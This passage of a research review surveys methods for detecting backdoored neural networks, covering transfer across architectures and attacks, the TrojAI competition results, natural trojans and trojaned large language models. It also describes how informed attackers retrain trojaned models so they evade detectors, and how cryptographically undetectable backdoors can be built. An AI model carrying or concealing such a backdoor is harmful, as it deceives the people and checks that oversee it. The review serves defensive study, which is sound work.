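Yang and colleagues designed ArcGen, built the benchmark and ran the competing methods, and no independent test of the detector seems to have been published. Results for the same detector can vary widely between groups. On ResNet18 models trained on GTSRB with BadNets triggers, Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.96 for MM-BD, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.57 in their evaluation of BPROM. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. ArcGen's reported advantage over MM-BD may therefore depend on the details of the set-up, and so may the results of the other comparisons.

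An independent test should also use architectures that nobody looked at while designing the detector. If the designers adjusted ArcGen after seeing results on MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, those architectures were only partly unseen. But the results stayed stable when Yang and colleagues varied λ and the interval between matching steps, so careful tuning is a less likely explanation for the gains.

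ArcGen assumes that backdoors have some effect that is common across architectures. To test this, Yang and colleagues acted as an attacker who knows how ArcGen extracts features. They trained groups of trojaned models with an additional loss that made features similar within an architecture and different between architectures. The models learned the ordinary task, but the attack success rate stayed near 0. Yang and colleagues conclude that most backdoor features do not depend on architecture.

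The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The additional loss may have been so strong that it prevented the backdoor from forming, and a weaker one might have allowed a compromise. Other attacks on ArcGen were more successful. An attacker who knew the whole detector could retrain trojaned models so that their features or scores resembled those of clean models, which lowered ArcGen's pooled AUC from 0.87 to about 0.70.

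### Other approaches to transfer

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, tried to describe every network in the same format without optimising any queries. Their method starts with a black image and changes one pixel at a time. For each pixel (i, j) and class k, it records the highest probability the network gives to that class:

S_k(i, j) = max over v of P(class k | black image with pixel (i, j) set to v)

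The result is one image per class, which a convolutional network classifies as clean or trojaned. A 28×28 digit image with 256 possible values per pixel requires about 200,000 queries, compared with ten for MNTD.

On MNIST, the detector classified 96% of LeNet-5 models correctly when it had trained on that architecture, and 85% when it had trained only on ResNet-8 and VGG-10. Accuracy was 77% on unseen ResNets, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 80% on unseen VGGs. These results are fairly good, because accuracy, unlike AUC, also depends on whether the threshold transfers. But they come from small digit classifiers, the easiest task in the literature, and accuracy on LeNet-5 still dropped even though the signature is the same size for every network.

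BPROM, the detector that gives each model a new task, has the best published result on an unseen architecture, with an AUC of 1.00 on MobileNetV2s. The test covered three attacks, WaNet and two that adapt to avoid detection. The F1 score, which combines the share of trojaned models caught with the share of flagged models that are trojaned, was also 1.00, so both the ranking and the threshold transferred.

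One likely reason is that BPROM adjusts its inputs to each suspect model, whereas MNTD and ArcGen send every model the same fixed queries. If an architecture responds differently to the border of pixels, this adjustment can compensate. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one pair of architectures in one direction, and the ArcGen comparison did not include BPROM. Running BPROM and ArcGen on the same suspect models would show whether adjusting the inputs works better than aligning the outputs.

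A simpler repair would be to standardise each score against clean models of the suspect's own architecture:

s' = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the clean models' scores. This would fix the opening example, and Khilar's method for language models already does something similar for each base model. It requires the defender to know the architecture and train a few clean models, but no trojaned ones. It cannot help when the AUC within the architecture is already near 0.5. Comparing ArcGen with a standardised MNTD would show how much of ArcGen's improvement in pooled AUC comes from removing simple shifts.

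### What a fair test of topological features would need

Yang and colleagues mention the topological detector among earlier methods, but they compared ArcGen only with black-box detectors, so their benchmark doesn't directly measure how well topological features transfer. These features have the same format for every architecture, but so do the outputs MNTD collects from a fixed set of queries, and MNTD still failed on GTSRB.

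The ArcGen models would be suitable for a test if researchers also had access to the models' activations. The computing time is manageable. Zheng and colleagues reported 28 seconds per model for 1,496 neurons. At that rate, the persistence diagrams for all 16,896 models would take about 131 hours on one processor core, not counting the time to record activations and compute correlations.

Experimenters should choose the neurons in advance, taking the same number from each architecture and spreading them the same way from early to late layers. Otherwise, a difference in sampling could be mistaken for a difference between architectures. Every model for a given task should also receive the same input images.

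Training a detector on some architectures and testing it on the others would give an AUC for each unseen architecture. A second detector, trained on models of the test architecture, would show how much of any weakness comes from the change of architecture and how much from backdoors that are hard to detect there. The pooled AUC and the false alarm rate at a threshold chosen on the training architectures would show whether the scores shift. DenseNets, which the ArcGen benchmark lacks, would be worth adding because they have built-in connections between distant layers.

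The comparison should also separate the effect of the features from the effect of the training method. ArcGen's alignment layers can take any list of numbers, including the 12 topological features, so researchers could test both these features and query answers with and without the alignment losses. If the topological features transferred well without the losses, that would be strong evidence that a backdoor's topology is similar across architectures. Good transfer that depended on the losses would be mostly due to alignment.

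## Detecting attack types absent from training

An attack can be new to a detector because it uses a new trigger or because it alters images in a new way. If the detector was trained on models backdoored with square patches, a heart-shaped patch is a new trigger of a known kind, since a fixed mask and pattern can still describe it. A slight warp of the whole image is a new kind of attack because it moves pixels around, which no fixed mask and pattern can describe.

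Most published tests of unfamiliar triggers, including the original ones for MNTD and litmus patterns, stay within the formula. Fewer experiments go beyond it. Besides patches and faint overlays (blended triggers), the ones below involve four types of attack:

- A sinusoidal trigger (SIG) adds stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave.
- A warping trigger (WaNet) bends the image slightly without adding any pattern.
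- A colour-quantisation trigger (BppAttack) reduces the number of shades in the image and uses dithering, a scattering of pixels, to disguise the loss.
- A source-specific backdoor can use any kind of trigger but responds only to images from certain classes.

SIG most resembles the attacks that earlier detectors trained on, since its stripes are much like a blended pattern. WaNet and BppAttack resemble them less, and *DISTIL* (2025) classes BppAttack among the attacks whose trigger varies by image.

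In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran asked trained participants to tell 25 warped traffic signs from the 25 originals, mixed together. They misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier attacks. But an attack that is hard to see in an image is not necessarily hard to detect in a model, because a model-level detector does not use triggered images.

### New attacks compared with new architectures

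Yang and colleagues tested the detectors MNTD, litmus patterns and ArcGen on three attacks absent from the shadow models: SIG, WaNet and BppAttack. They trained 256 SIG models per architecture on MNIST, and 64 models per architecture on GTSRB for each of the other two attacks.

The table gives average AUCs, first for two seen architectures (SENet18 and ResNet18) and then for three unseen ones (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0). The rows for patch and blended triggers show how each detector performed on attacks seen in training, with the same architectures.

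| Suspect models | Kind of attack | MNTD | Litmus patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | familiar | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| MNIST, blended | familiar | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.89 |
| MNIST, SIG | new | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.89 |
| GTSRB, patch | familiar | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.80 |
| GTSRB, blended | familiar | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
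| GTSRB, WaNet | new | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| GTSRB, BppAttack | new | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.81 |

Detection AUC fell far more on new architectures than on new attacks. On the three new attacks, moving from seen to unseen architectures lowered the average AUC by 18 to 31 points for MNTD, 22 to 43 for litmus patterns and 7 to 18 for ArcGen. On seen architectures, MNTD and ArcGen detected the new attacks about as well as the familiar ones, or better. Litmus patterns did worse on SIG, but not on the other two new attacks.

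Testing on new attacks also did not lower ArcGen's scores further when the architecture was new. On GTSRB, its average on unseen architectures was 0.80 for each of the two familiar attacks and 0.81 for each of the two new ones. New ImageNet classes, by contrast, lowered ArcGen's scores mainly when the architecture was also new.

Litmus patterns also ranked EfficientNetB0 models in the wrong order for WaNet and BppAttack, with AUCs of 0.31 and 0.34, so the reversal probably depends more on the architecture than on the trigger.

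### What each kind of evidence assumes

On GTSRB, MNTD's shadow models had patches and overlays, yet on seen architectures it detected WaNet with an AUC of 1.00 and patches with only 0.88. This contradicts the expectation that optimised queries should work best on triggers that resemble those in the shadow models, especially if the queries succeed by containing fragments of such triggers.

One explanation is that backdoors change a network's outputs in similar ways whatever the trigger looks like. Another is that the detectors responded to an unusual training procedure. WaNet and BppAttack modify both the training images and the training procedure, while the clean models in the comparison were the same normally trained ones as before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train clean models with the modified procedures but no backdoor. If MNTD flagged those too, its high AUCs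 would overstate how well it detects backdoors.

Topological detection relies on a different assumption, that a backdoor creates a shortcut from early layers. This suits small local patches, so other kinds of trigger should leave a weaker sign. The loop measurements by Dolatabadi and colleagues fit this expectation for WaNet but less well for ISSBA, an invisible trigger that left nearly as strong a sign as a fixed patch. Nobody seems to have trained the full topological detector on patches and tested it on another kind of attack, so the expectation is only partly tested.

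If both sets of results hold, WaNet is the hardest of these attacks to detect from loops and one of the easiest to detect from queries. A defender with white-box access could therefore benefit from using both.

For evidence from the final layer, what matters is how far the trigger moves the network's internal features. Suppose it moves them from f(x) to f(x) + δ. The target label t then beats another label j if

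(wₜ − wⱼ)·f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

where w and b are each label's weights and bias. When δ is large, larger weights in its direction are enough to make the backdoor work. When δ is small, the network has to rely more on the bias or on fine adjustments to a few weights.

Yu and colleagues looked for these effects in individual CIFAR-10 models. A blended trigger gave the target label unusually large weights in a GoogLeNet but raised the bias instead in a ResNet18. A detector trained on blended triggers in ResNets and patches in GoogLeNets may therefore still miss a blended trigger in a GoogLeNet.

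Source-specific backdoors remain a gap in the evidence for MNTD and ArcGen. The shadow models of both respond to the trigger on every class, and the experiments by Yang and colleagues did not include a source-specific attack. Zhang and colleagues list MNTD among the methods that do not cover such attacks. (Litmus patterns are an exception, because Kolouri and colleagues trained them on backdoors with a single source class.)

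### Detectors that assume little about the attack

Some detectors do without labelled trojaned models and look for an effect that any backdoor should have. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues reason that a trojaned network must give the trigger's features priority over those of the image's true class. This should leave a trace in the later layers, whatever the trigger looks like.

Their detector, FreeEagle, needs white-box access but no images. It works as follows:

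1. Split the network at a middle layer (or around the tenth layer, if the network is very deep).
2. For each class, search for activations at that layer that the remaining layers confidently assign to the class.
3. Feed in each class's activations and record the small probabilities that go to the other classes.
4. Check whether one class receives unusually high probabilities from the others, which would suggest that it is a backdoor's target.

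If v lists the average probability each class receives from the others' activations, and Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of v, the basic score is

M = (max(v) − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also give each other high probabilities. A weak backdoor can then add one more high value to the list, which lowers M instead of raising it. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is from a typical clean value in either direction.

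The table shows the share of trojaned models that FreeEagle detected for patch, blended and filter triggers, in that order. A filter trigger changes the appearance of the whole image, for example by making it look like an old photograph. The false alarm rate was between 1% and 5% throughout.

| Models | Backdoor affects every class | Backdoor is source-specific |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99% / 99% / 100% | 89% / 76% / 84% |
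| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 99% / 86% / 99% | 74% / 73% / 78% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98% / 73% / 85% | 71% / 72% / 74% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 97% / 81% / 79% | 78% / 70% / 72% |

FreeEagle's average detection rate falls from 91% for backdoors that affect every class to 76% for source-specific ones. Neural Cleanse's falls from 66% to 11%, because it searches for a trigger that works on every class. Fu and colleagues explain that a source-specific trigger only has to outweigh the features of its source classes, so it leaves a weaker trace. FreeEagle also detected 62% of models whose trigger was a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a sheep.

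These figures use a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, architecture and attack. When Fu and colleagues applied one threshold to all the models, FreeEagle caught 65% of the trojaned ones. The next best method, which needs clean images as well as the model, caught 33%. A user who does not know the attack should expect a rate closer to 65%. In nearly all of these tests, each dataset had its own architecture, so the results do not show how much of the drop is due to architecture.

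FreeEagle's one assumption about the attack is that a single class attracts the others. All-to-all backdoors violate this assumption. When Mirzaei and colleagues tested FreeEagle on ResNet18 models, its average accuracy was 76% for backdoors with one target and 59% for all-to-all backdoors.

Mirzaei and colleagues' own detector, TRODO, does not look for a target class. They argue that poisoned training distorts a network's decision boundaries and leaves "blind spots", where the network confidently classifies images that have nothing to do with its task. TRODO takes n such images and alters each one slightly to raise the network's confidence. Its score is the average gain:

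S(f) = (1/n)·Σᵢ [c(xᵢ*) − c(xᵢ)], where ‖xᵢ* − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here c(x) is the highest probability the network gives to any class for image x, xᵢ* is the altered version of xᵢ, and ε limits the size of the change. Confidence should rise more in a trojaned network than in a clean one. The starting images can be heavily distorted versions of a few clean images or, if the defender has none, distorted photographs from an unrelated collection.

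The main test used eight attacks and five datasets, with 160 clean and 160 trojaned ResNet18s for each dataset and type of label change. TRODO's average accuracy was 91% for backdoors with one target and 88% for all-to-all backdoors. Without clean images, it was 79% for both. Accuracy for each attack, averaged over the datasets, ranged from 83% for ISSBA to 99% for BppAttack, and was 90% for both patches and WaNet.

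Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, in linear and simple two-layer networks, sensitivity to small input changes grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data. In the experiments, TRODO was still 89% accurate on backdoors with one target when only 1% of the data was poisoned, although the proof might suggest that such light poisoning would escape detection.

The results for the competing methods are harder to trust. On all-to-all backdoors, MNTD averaged 24% accuracy and Neural Cleanse 23%. Half the models were clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 50%. Mirzaei and colleagues set Neural Cleanse to a 5% false alarm rate, so it should have scored about 47% or more even if it missed every trojaned model. The low scores may therefore come from a problem with the thresholds or the implementation. MNTD's score also conflicts with its originally reported AUCs of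 0.98 to 1.00 on all-to-all backdoors.

TRODO does not learn from trojaned models, so the distinction between seen and unseen attacks does not apply to it. Architecture still affects its accuracy, which on backdoors with one target was 89% for PreAct ResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet18, and 83% for a vision transformer. The defender sets both ε and the detection threshold using a clean network of the suspect model's architecture, and has to repeat this for each new architecture. With the default image collection, ε was 0.048 for ResNet18 and 0.061 for the transformer. On the TrojAI image models, where attacks and architectures both vary, accuracy ranged from 86% in Round 0 to 61% in Round 11.

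BARBIE, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, also compares a suspect model with what is normal for clean ones. It measures how strongly the internal features of one class dominate those of another when the two are mixed. If v_b and v_k are typical features for classes b and k, and h is the later part of the network, then

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which h((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) gives class k

A high value means that class b's features are hard to override. Zhang and colleagues show averages of 0.44 and 0.52 for individual classes in a clean CIFAR-10 network. A patch backdoor raised the target class's average to 0.65 because the trigger's features dominated all others, but a trigger that varied from image to image lowered it to 0.17. A detector that looked only for high values would have missed the second attack.

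Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models with 14 types of attack. Its average detection rate for trojaned models was higher than that of seven other methods by 17 percentage points for attacks on every class, 28 for source-specific attacks and 43 for triggers that vary from image to image, which differ most from a fixed patch.

FreeEagle, TRODO and BARBIE compare a model with a standard for clean models instead of assuming a particular kind of attack, so they can flag attacks nobody anticipated. However, the standard may not transfer to a new architecture unless the defender trains a few clean networks of that design.

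Two recent methods reduce the need for trojaned examples in other ways. *Lie Detector* compares models for the same task from two independent providers, using a similarity measure that works across different architectures. The comparison presumably fails if both providers plant the same backdoor, and the user has to pay for two models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* needs no images and no knowledge of the attack. The defender sends inputs directly to the last part of the network and reads its outputs, but must know the architecture.

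### Informed attackers and the limits of detection

Most of these results concern attackers who did not design the backdoor to avoid the detector. An attacker with full knowledge of litmus patterns can defeat them. Xu and colleagues designed robust MNTD for attackers who know the detection method. It randomises part of the detector, so the attacker does not know which version will check the model. Its reported AUC was about 0.90.

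Against some backdoors, even a secret or randomised detector cannot work. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell trojaned models from clean ones. Formally, for every test T that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|P(T(f₁) = 1) − P(T(f₀) = 1)|

is negligible, where f₁ is a random trojaned model and f₀ a random clean one. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the length of the attacker's secret key.

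This definition also limits a detector's AUC. Suppose an efficient detector had an AUC of A on such models. A defender could train a new clean model, score both it and the suspect, and call the suspect trojaned if it scored higher, tossing a coin to break ties. This test would call a trojaned suspect trojaned with probability A and a clean one trojaned with probability ½. The definition requires the difference between these probabilities to be negligible, so A must be negligibly close to ½, the AUC of random guessing.

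Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist under two sets of assumptions:

- With black-box access, any classifier can have an undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. The trigger works like a signature that only the attacker can produce, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the trojaned and original models differ. This covers every detector that relies only on queries, including litmus patterns, MNTD and ArcGen, but someone who can read the weights might still find the backdoor.
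- With white-box access, the proof covers a much narrower class of models, in which the hidden layer is random and training adjusts only the output layer. It assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to problems about lattices (regular grids of points), has no efficient solution. The backdoor then stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. A similar result for simple networks with one random hidden layer assumes that another statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

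Neither theorem shows that ordinary data poisoning produces an undetectable backdoor in a ResNet or a transformer, and the benchmark results suggest that it usually does not. But those results cannot rule out backdoors designed to be undetectable, because the test collections contain no such backdoors.

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives procedures for doing this when a task's correct labels closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. Image classification is not known to meet this condition.

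## What detection competitions show about transfer

In most of the studies so far, the researchers who designed a detector also built the models they tested it on. In a competition, the organisers build the clean and trojaned models, and the competing teams have to judge models they have never seen.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Each round of the TrojAI competition focused on one kind of task. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

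For each round, the organisers built one collection of models and split it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training models with their labels. They kept the test models on a server at NIST, where teams could submit a detector for scoring about every 12 hours. Detectors ran there without internet access, so nobody could inspect the models and help. The organisers used the holdout set, which was also hidden, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

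The table shows the number of models in some of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, August 2020 | image classification | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Round 3, December 2020 | image classification | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| Round 4, February 2021 | image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Round 9, January 2022 | several language tasks | 210 | 420 | 420 |
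| Round 11, September 2022 | image classification | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Round 13, February 2023 | object detection | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| April 2024 | large language models | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | large language models | 11 | 136 | none |

The training sets shrank partly by design. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers wanted detectors that needed few examples, and in some late rounds they released only one clean and one trojaned model.

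To check for overfitting, the organisers ran the Round 4 detectors on the training, test and holdout models. Many detectors did better on the training models than on the two hidden sets. But they did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so teams had apparently not exploited the leaderboard. Because all three sets came from the same collection, this check measures performance on new models of a familiar kind, not transfer to a new architecture or attack.

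### Running detectors on other rounds

In a stricter check, each detector submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4 was run on the models from the other two rounds. The table summarises how Reese and colleagues describe the results for the three teams they discuss. It uses the team names from the leaderboard, where several organisations often entered as one team.

| Team | Round 2 detectors | Round 3 detectors | Round 4 detectors |
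|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good on Round 2, slight transfer to 3, poor on 4 | good on Round 3, several also good on 2, none good on 4 | good on Round 4, some also good on 2 and fair on 3 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | good on Round 2, slight transfer to 3 and 4 | fairly good on Round 3, limited transfer to 2 and 4 | good on Round 4, poor on 2 and 3 |
| ARM-UCSD | not discussed | good on Round 3, poor on 2 and 4 | not discussed |

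Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was the only team whose detectors clearly worked on more rounds as the programme went on, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for TrojAI. However, the additional rounds were all earlier than the one each detector was built for. By the time a team built its Round 4 detector, the training models from Rounds 2 and 3 were already public, and teams did learn to use earlier rounds. Good results on Round 2 may therefore show that a detector still worked on familiar models, not that it could handle new ones. No team's detectors transferred well from an earlier round to a later one.

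Several things changed between the rounds. The Round 2 models had no adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs so that small changes are less likely to fool it. The Round 4 models had varying amounts of it, and a trojaned model could contain one or two triggers. The published analysis shows that detectors were specialised to their rounds, but it does not show why, because it does not separate the effects of these changes or break the results down by architecture.

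The scoring adds another uncertainty. The analysis used cross-entropy, on which a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69 and lower is better. The organisers considered a round beaten at about half that value. Suppose a detector gives every clean model a probability of 0.90 of being trojaned and every trojaned model 0.99. It ranks the models perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but if half of them are trojaned its cross-entropy is

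½·(−ln 0.10) + ½·(−ln 0.99) ≈ 1.16

which is much worse than guessing. Some of the failures between rounds could therefore be shifts in the scores, which a few clean models from the new round would correct. Others could be failures to tell the models apart at all. Publishing the AUCs for the same runs would show which.

Researchers from Stony Brook University, who competed as part of SRI's team, entered many detectors in Round 4, and none came close to beating the round. Reese and colleagues do not say what method these entries used, so the results can't be taken as a test of topological detection, even though Chao Chen of Stony Brook is a co-author of the topological detector. SRI's team had another method based on persistent homology, TopoTrigger, which searches for the trigger and uses topology to favour a single connected patch over scattered pixels. On models from Rounds 1 and 4, it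 did better than the other methods published at the time.

The best sign of transfer between rounds comes from reinforcement learning. Another SRI detector measures how strongly each part of an agent's input affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. For example, an agent trojaned to walk into lava may lack a clean agent's negative response to lava. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in a round that used a simulated world with lava, and 0.98 in the next round, which randomised the world's layout. The team did not tune the detector for the new environments, but it is unclear whether they retrained its classifier on models from the second round. If they did, the result is weaker evidence of transfer.

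The organisers also tried to run older image detectors on the Round 11 models, which included vision transformers. This could have tested the detectors on a newer architecture, but the software had changed and they could not load the models.

### Why architecture seemed to matter so little

The organisers also examined which properties of a model made it hard to judge. They included only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85, a cross-entropy below 0.5 and results for more than half the models, though they relaxed these limits in a few difficult rounds. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then estimated how much each property shifted the detector's accuracy using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that contributed to it.

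In Round 4, architecture shifted accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 points for the number of classes and 8.4 for the share of training images with the trigger. The effect of architecture was also at most 2 points in two object detection rounds and three language rounds.

These averages hide large differences between teams. The table shows the share of Round 11 models that three teams' detectors judged correctly.

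| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

In Round 11, Perspecta-IUB's accuracy was 28 points lower on MobileNetV2 than on ResNet50. The team also developed detectors that use summary statistics, histograms and singular values of the weights, all of which depend on the architecture. If its Round 11 entries used these features, the gap is not surprising. In a later round on question answering, detectors correctly classified 94% of the MobileBERT models but only 74% of the TinyRoBERTa ones.

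TrojAI's detectors had probably trained on every architecture they were tested on, so a shift of 2 points or less does not necessarily conflict with the ArcGen benchmark, where MNTD did little better than guessing on traffic-sign models with unseen architectures. TrojAI's organisers made each round's training and test sets by splitting one collection. Huster and colleagues count three architectures among the Round 11 training models, and the results for the hidden models cover the same three.

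Their own detector's performance supports this. It needs a separate classifier for each architecture, so its AUC of 0.99 on the hidden Round 11 models would be very unlikely if many of them had unfamiliar architectures.

The two sets of results therefore describe different situations. A detector trained on ResNets and MobileNets can judge new examples of both about equally well, but that is no evidence that it can judge an EfficientNet. Selecting detectors by AUC also makes architecture look less important, because a detector that failed badly on one architecture was less likely to meet the AUC requirement.

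Even among familiar architectures, no simple rule predicts where trojans are harder to detect. In a round on malware in PDF files, detectors were less accurate on networks with seven or more layers (83%) than on shallower ones (90%). In a round on Android malware, they were more accurate on networks with at least five layers (95%) than on those with fewer (87%). Some of these patterns may be due to chance in which models were sampled. For Round 4, the organisers estimate that the properties they varied allow about 900 million models, and their analysis covers about 300.

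Different detectors tended to make different mistakes. When the organisers combined 17 detectors from three teams on Round 3 models, the average cross-entropy was 0.08 to 0.23 lower than when they combined detectors from only one team. A user could benefit from running several detectors, although this test used models from a single round.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge left even less room to study transfer, because each of its four detection tasks used one architecture. Another part of the competition asked entrants to create trojaned networks that were hard to detect. On the competition's forum, tak (2022) asked in *different arch* whether these networks could have a different architecture from the clean reference networks, and an organiser replied that they could not. The rule was sensible for that contest because a different architecture would have given the trojaned networks away,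 but it also means that high scores in the competition don't measure detection on an unseen architecture.

### Natural trojans

A clean model can acquire a weakness that works much like a backdoor, though nobody planted it. If nearly all the schools in a set of aerial photographs have football pitches and military bases do not, a classifier may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An attacker who discovered this could use a pitch as a trigger, adding one to a base to disguise it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying intent.

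They are a problem for detectors that search for triggers, because the search can succeed on a clean model. Purdue University's team developed a filter for these cases called Ex-Ray. Suppose the search finds a patch that makes the model classify images of class V as class T. Ex-Ray then does the following:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons in one layer for which exchanging activations between ordinary V and T images also exchanges the model's predictions. These neurons represent the natural difference between the two classes.
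2. It repeats the procedure with V images and the same images with the patch added. These neurons represent the effect of the patch.
3. It compares the two sets. If they overlap substantially, it treats the patch as natural and does not count it as evidence of a trojan.

If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that works by changing the nose uses a natural difference between them, whereas a planted trigger should work through other neurons. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, another trigger-search method, by 17% to 41%. Ex-Ray needs white-box access and clean images of both classes.

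The organisers looked for natural trojans among the false alarms. They picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors flagged as trojaned. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In Round 5, which used models that classify the sentiment of reviews, they made up 36 of 252. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in the round.

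Those shared false alarms have at least two possible explanations. The grocery reviews may have created natural trojans, or they may have produced unusual models that the detectors were not built to handle. In the second case, the false alarms are a failure of transfer caused by a change in training data rather than architecture.

The role of adversarial training is also unclear. Purdue's team found that natural triggers were common in models trained without it, such as those in Round 2. But in Rounds 4 and 5, the clean models that detectors often flagged tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Both findings can be true if many of the flagged models have no natural trigger and were flagged for some other reason.

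In a more direct experiment, researchers optimised patches to fool clean and trojaned models from Round 11. Large patches often worked on both. The most relevant patches were small and placed on the traffic sign, like the triggers in that round. In trojaned models, the optimisation sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to that trigger's target label. After the researchers removed the rediscovered triggers, no other small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

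Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans are weaker than planted ones and did not distort the competition's results. That conclusion is reasonable for Round 11, but the round was a poor place to look for natural trojans because only one of its 108 clean models was often mistaken for a trojaned one. The same experiment on Round 5 would have been more informative, but also harder because it would need to search for words instead of patches.

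Weaknesses of this kind do not have to involve a visible object. For an image of class y, the organisers measure the effect of changing some other property from z′ to z as

P(error | z, y) − P(error | z′, y)

The organisers applied this to a vision transformer that classifies satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The calculation assumes that the properties are independent of each other and of the class, which is doubtful for time of day and location. The organisers suggest checking whether models with larger effects also cause more false alarms, but did not do so.

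Natural trojans can affect transfer because they vary with the data and the training method. A threshold that gives few false alarms on one collection of clean models may give many on another, even if the detector identifies planted trojans equally well in both settings. Topological detectors could have the same problem, since long-lived loops also appear in biased networks that nobody has tampered with.

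### Large language models in TrojAI

TrojAI's early models for language tasks were relatively small, such as versions of BERT, but the 2024 rounds used large language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The organisers fine-tuned public models because training from scratch would have cost too much. This should have helped weight-based detectors, which can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes.

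In the first of these rounds, in April 2024, the best entries from four teams had a perfect AUC on just 12 test models. If half of the models were trojaned, random scores would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models cannot represent many kinds of backdoor.

SRI's entry used the fact that a trojaned model has memorised an unusual pair of texts, the trigger and the response. For a beginning x and a continuation y, it computes

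score(x, y) = P(x, y)·log[P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

The fraction inside the logarithm equals P(y | x) / P(y), the factor by which the beginning makes the continuation more likely. If a sentence normally has a probability of one in a million but a probability of 0.9 after a certain phrase, the factor is 900,000. The detector generates text from the model, splits it at different points and flags the model if a score is suspiciously high, so the defender does not have to know the trigger.

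The same score also helps to find ordinary training text that a model has memorised. A clean model that has memorised a licence agreement or a poem might therefore cause a false alarm. Different families of language model may also memorise different amounts.

The perfect results did not transfer well to weaker backdoors. In the original test, every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. When the organisers tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers, some did much worse, and in the worst case performance fell to about the level of guessing. But in a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, AUC typically dropped by less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers worked poorly.

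Detectors did far worse in the October 2024 round, which tested them on 136 instruction-tuned models. Every entry had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Always answering 0.5 would have given a lower cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues left this round out of their sensitivity analysis because no detector was good enough to analyse, so it is unclear whether the backdoors, the models or the lack of training examples made the task so hard.

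Some evidence suggests that a backdoor leaves a clear trace inside a language model. For models built for the April round, the organisers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations after each layer. The best probe for each backdoor detected when it was active with an average AUC of 0.94. For most backdoors, probe accuracy was close to its peak by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes worked best when the model had learned to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, with an AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average AUC was 0.87.

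Training these probes requires inputs that contain the real trigger, so they do not solve the detection problem. Each probe was also trained and tested on the same model. Still, the results suggest that the signal exists and that the hard part is finding the right inputs or directions to examine.

### The programme's verdict as models grow

Reese and colleagues judge that weight analysis works best on small models and when the defender has clean and trojaned examples for comparison. In large models, the changes made by a backdoor become too small to stand out statistically. Searching for the trigger lost less effectiveness as models grew, but it takes much more computation. How much more depends partly on the method. K-Arm, another detector from Purdue's team, concentrates on the labels whose candidate triggers are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods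 that examine every label fully.

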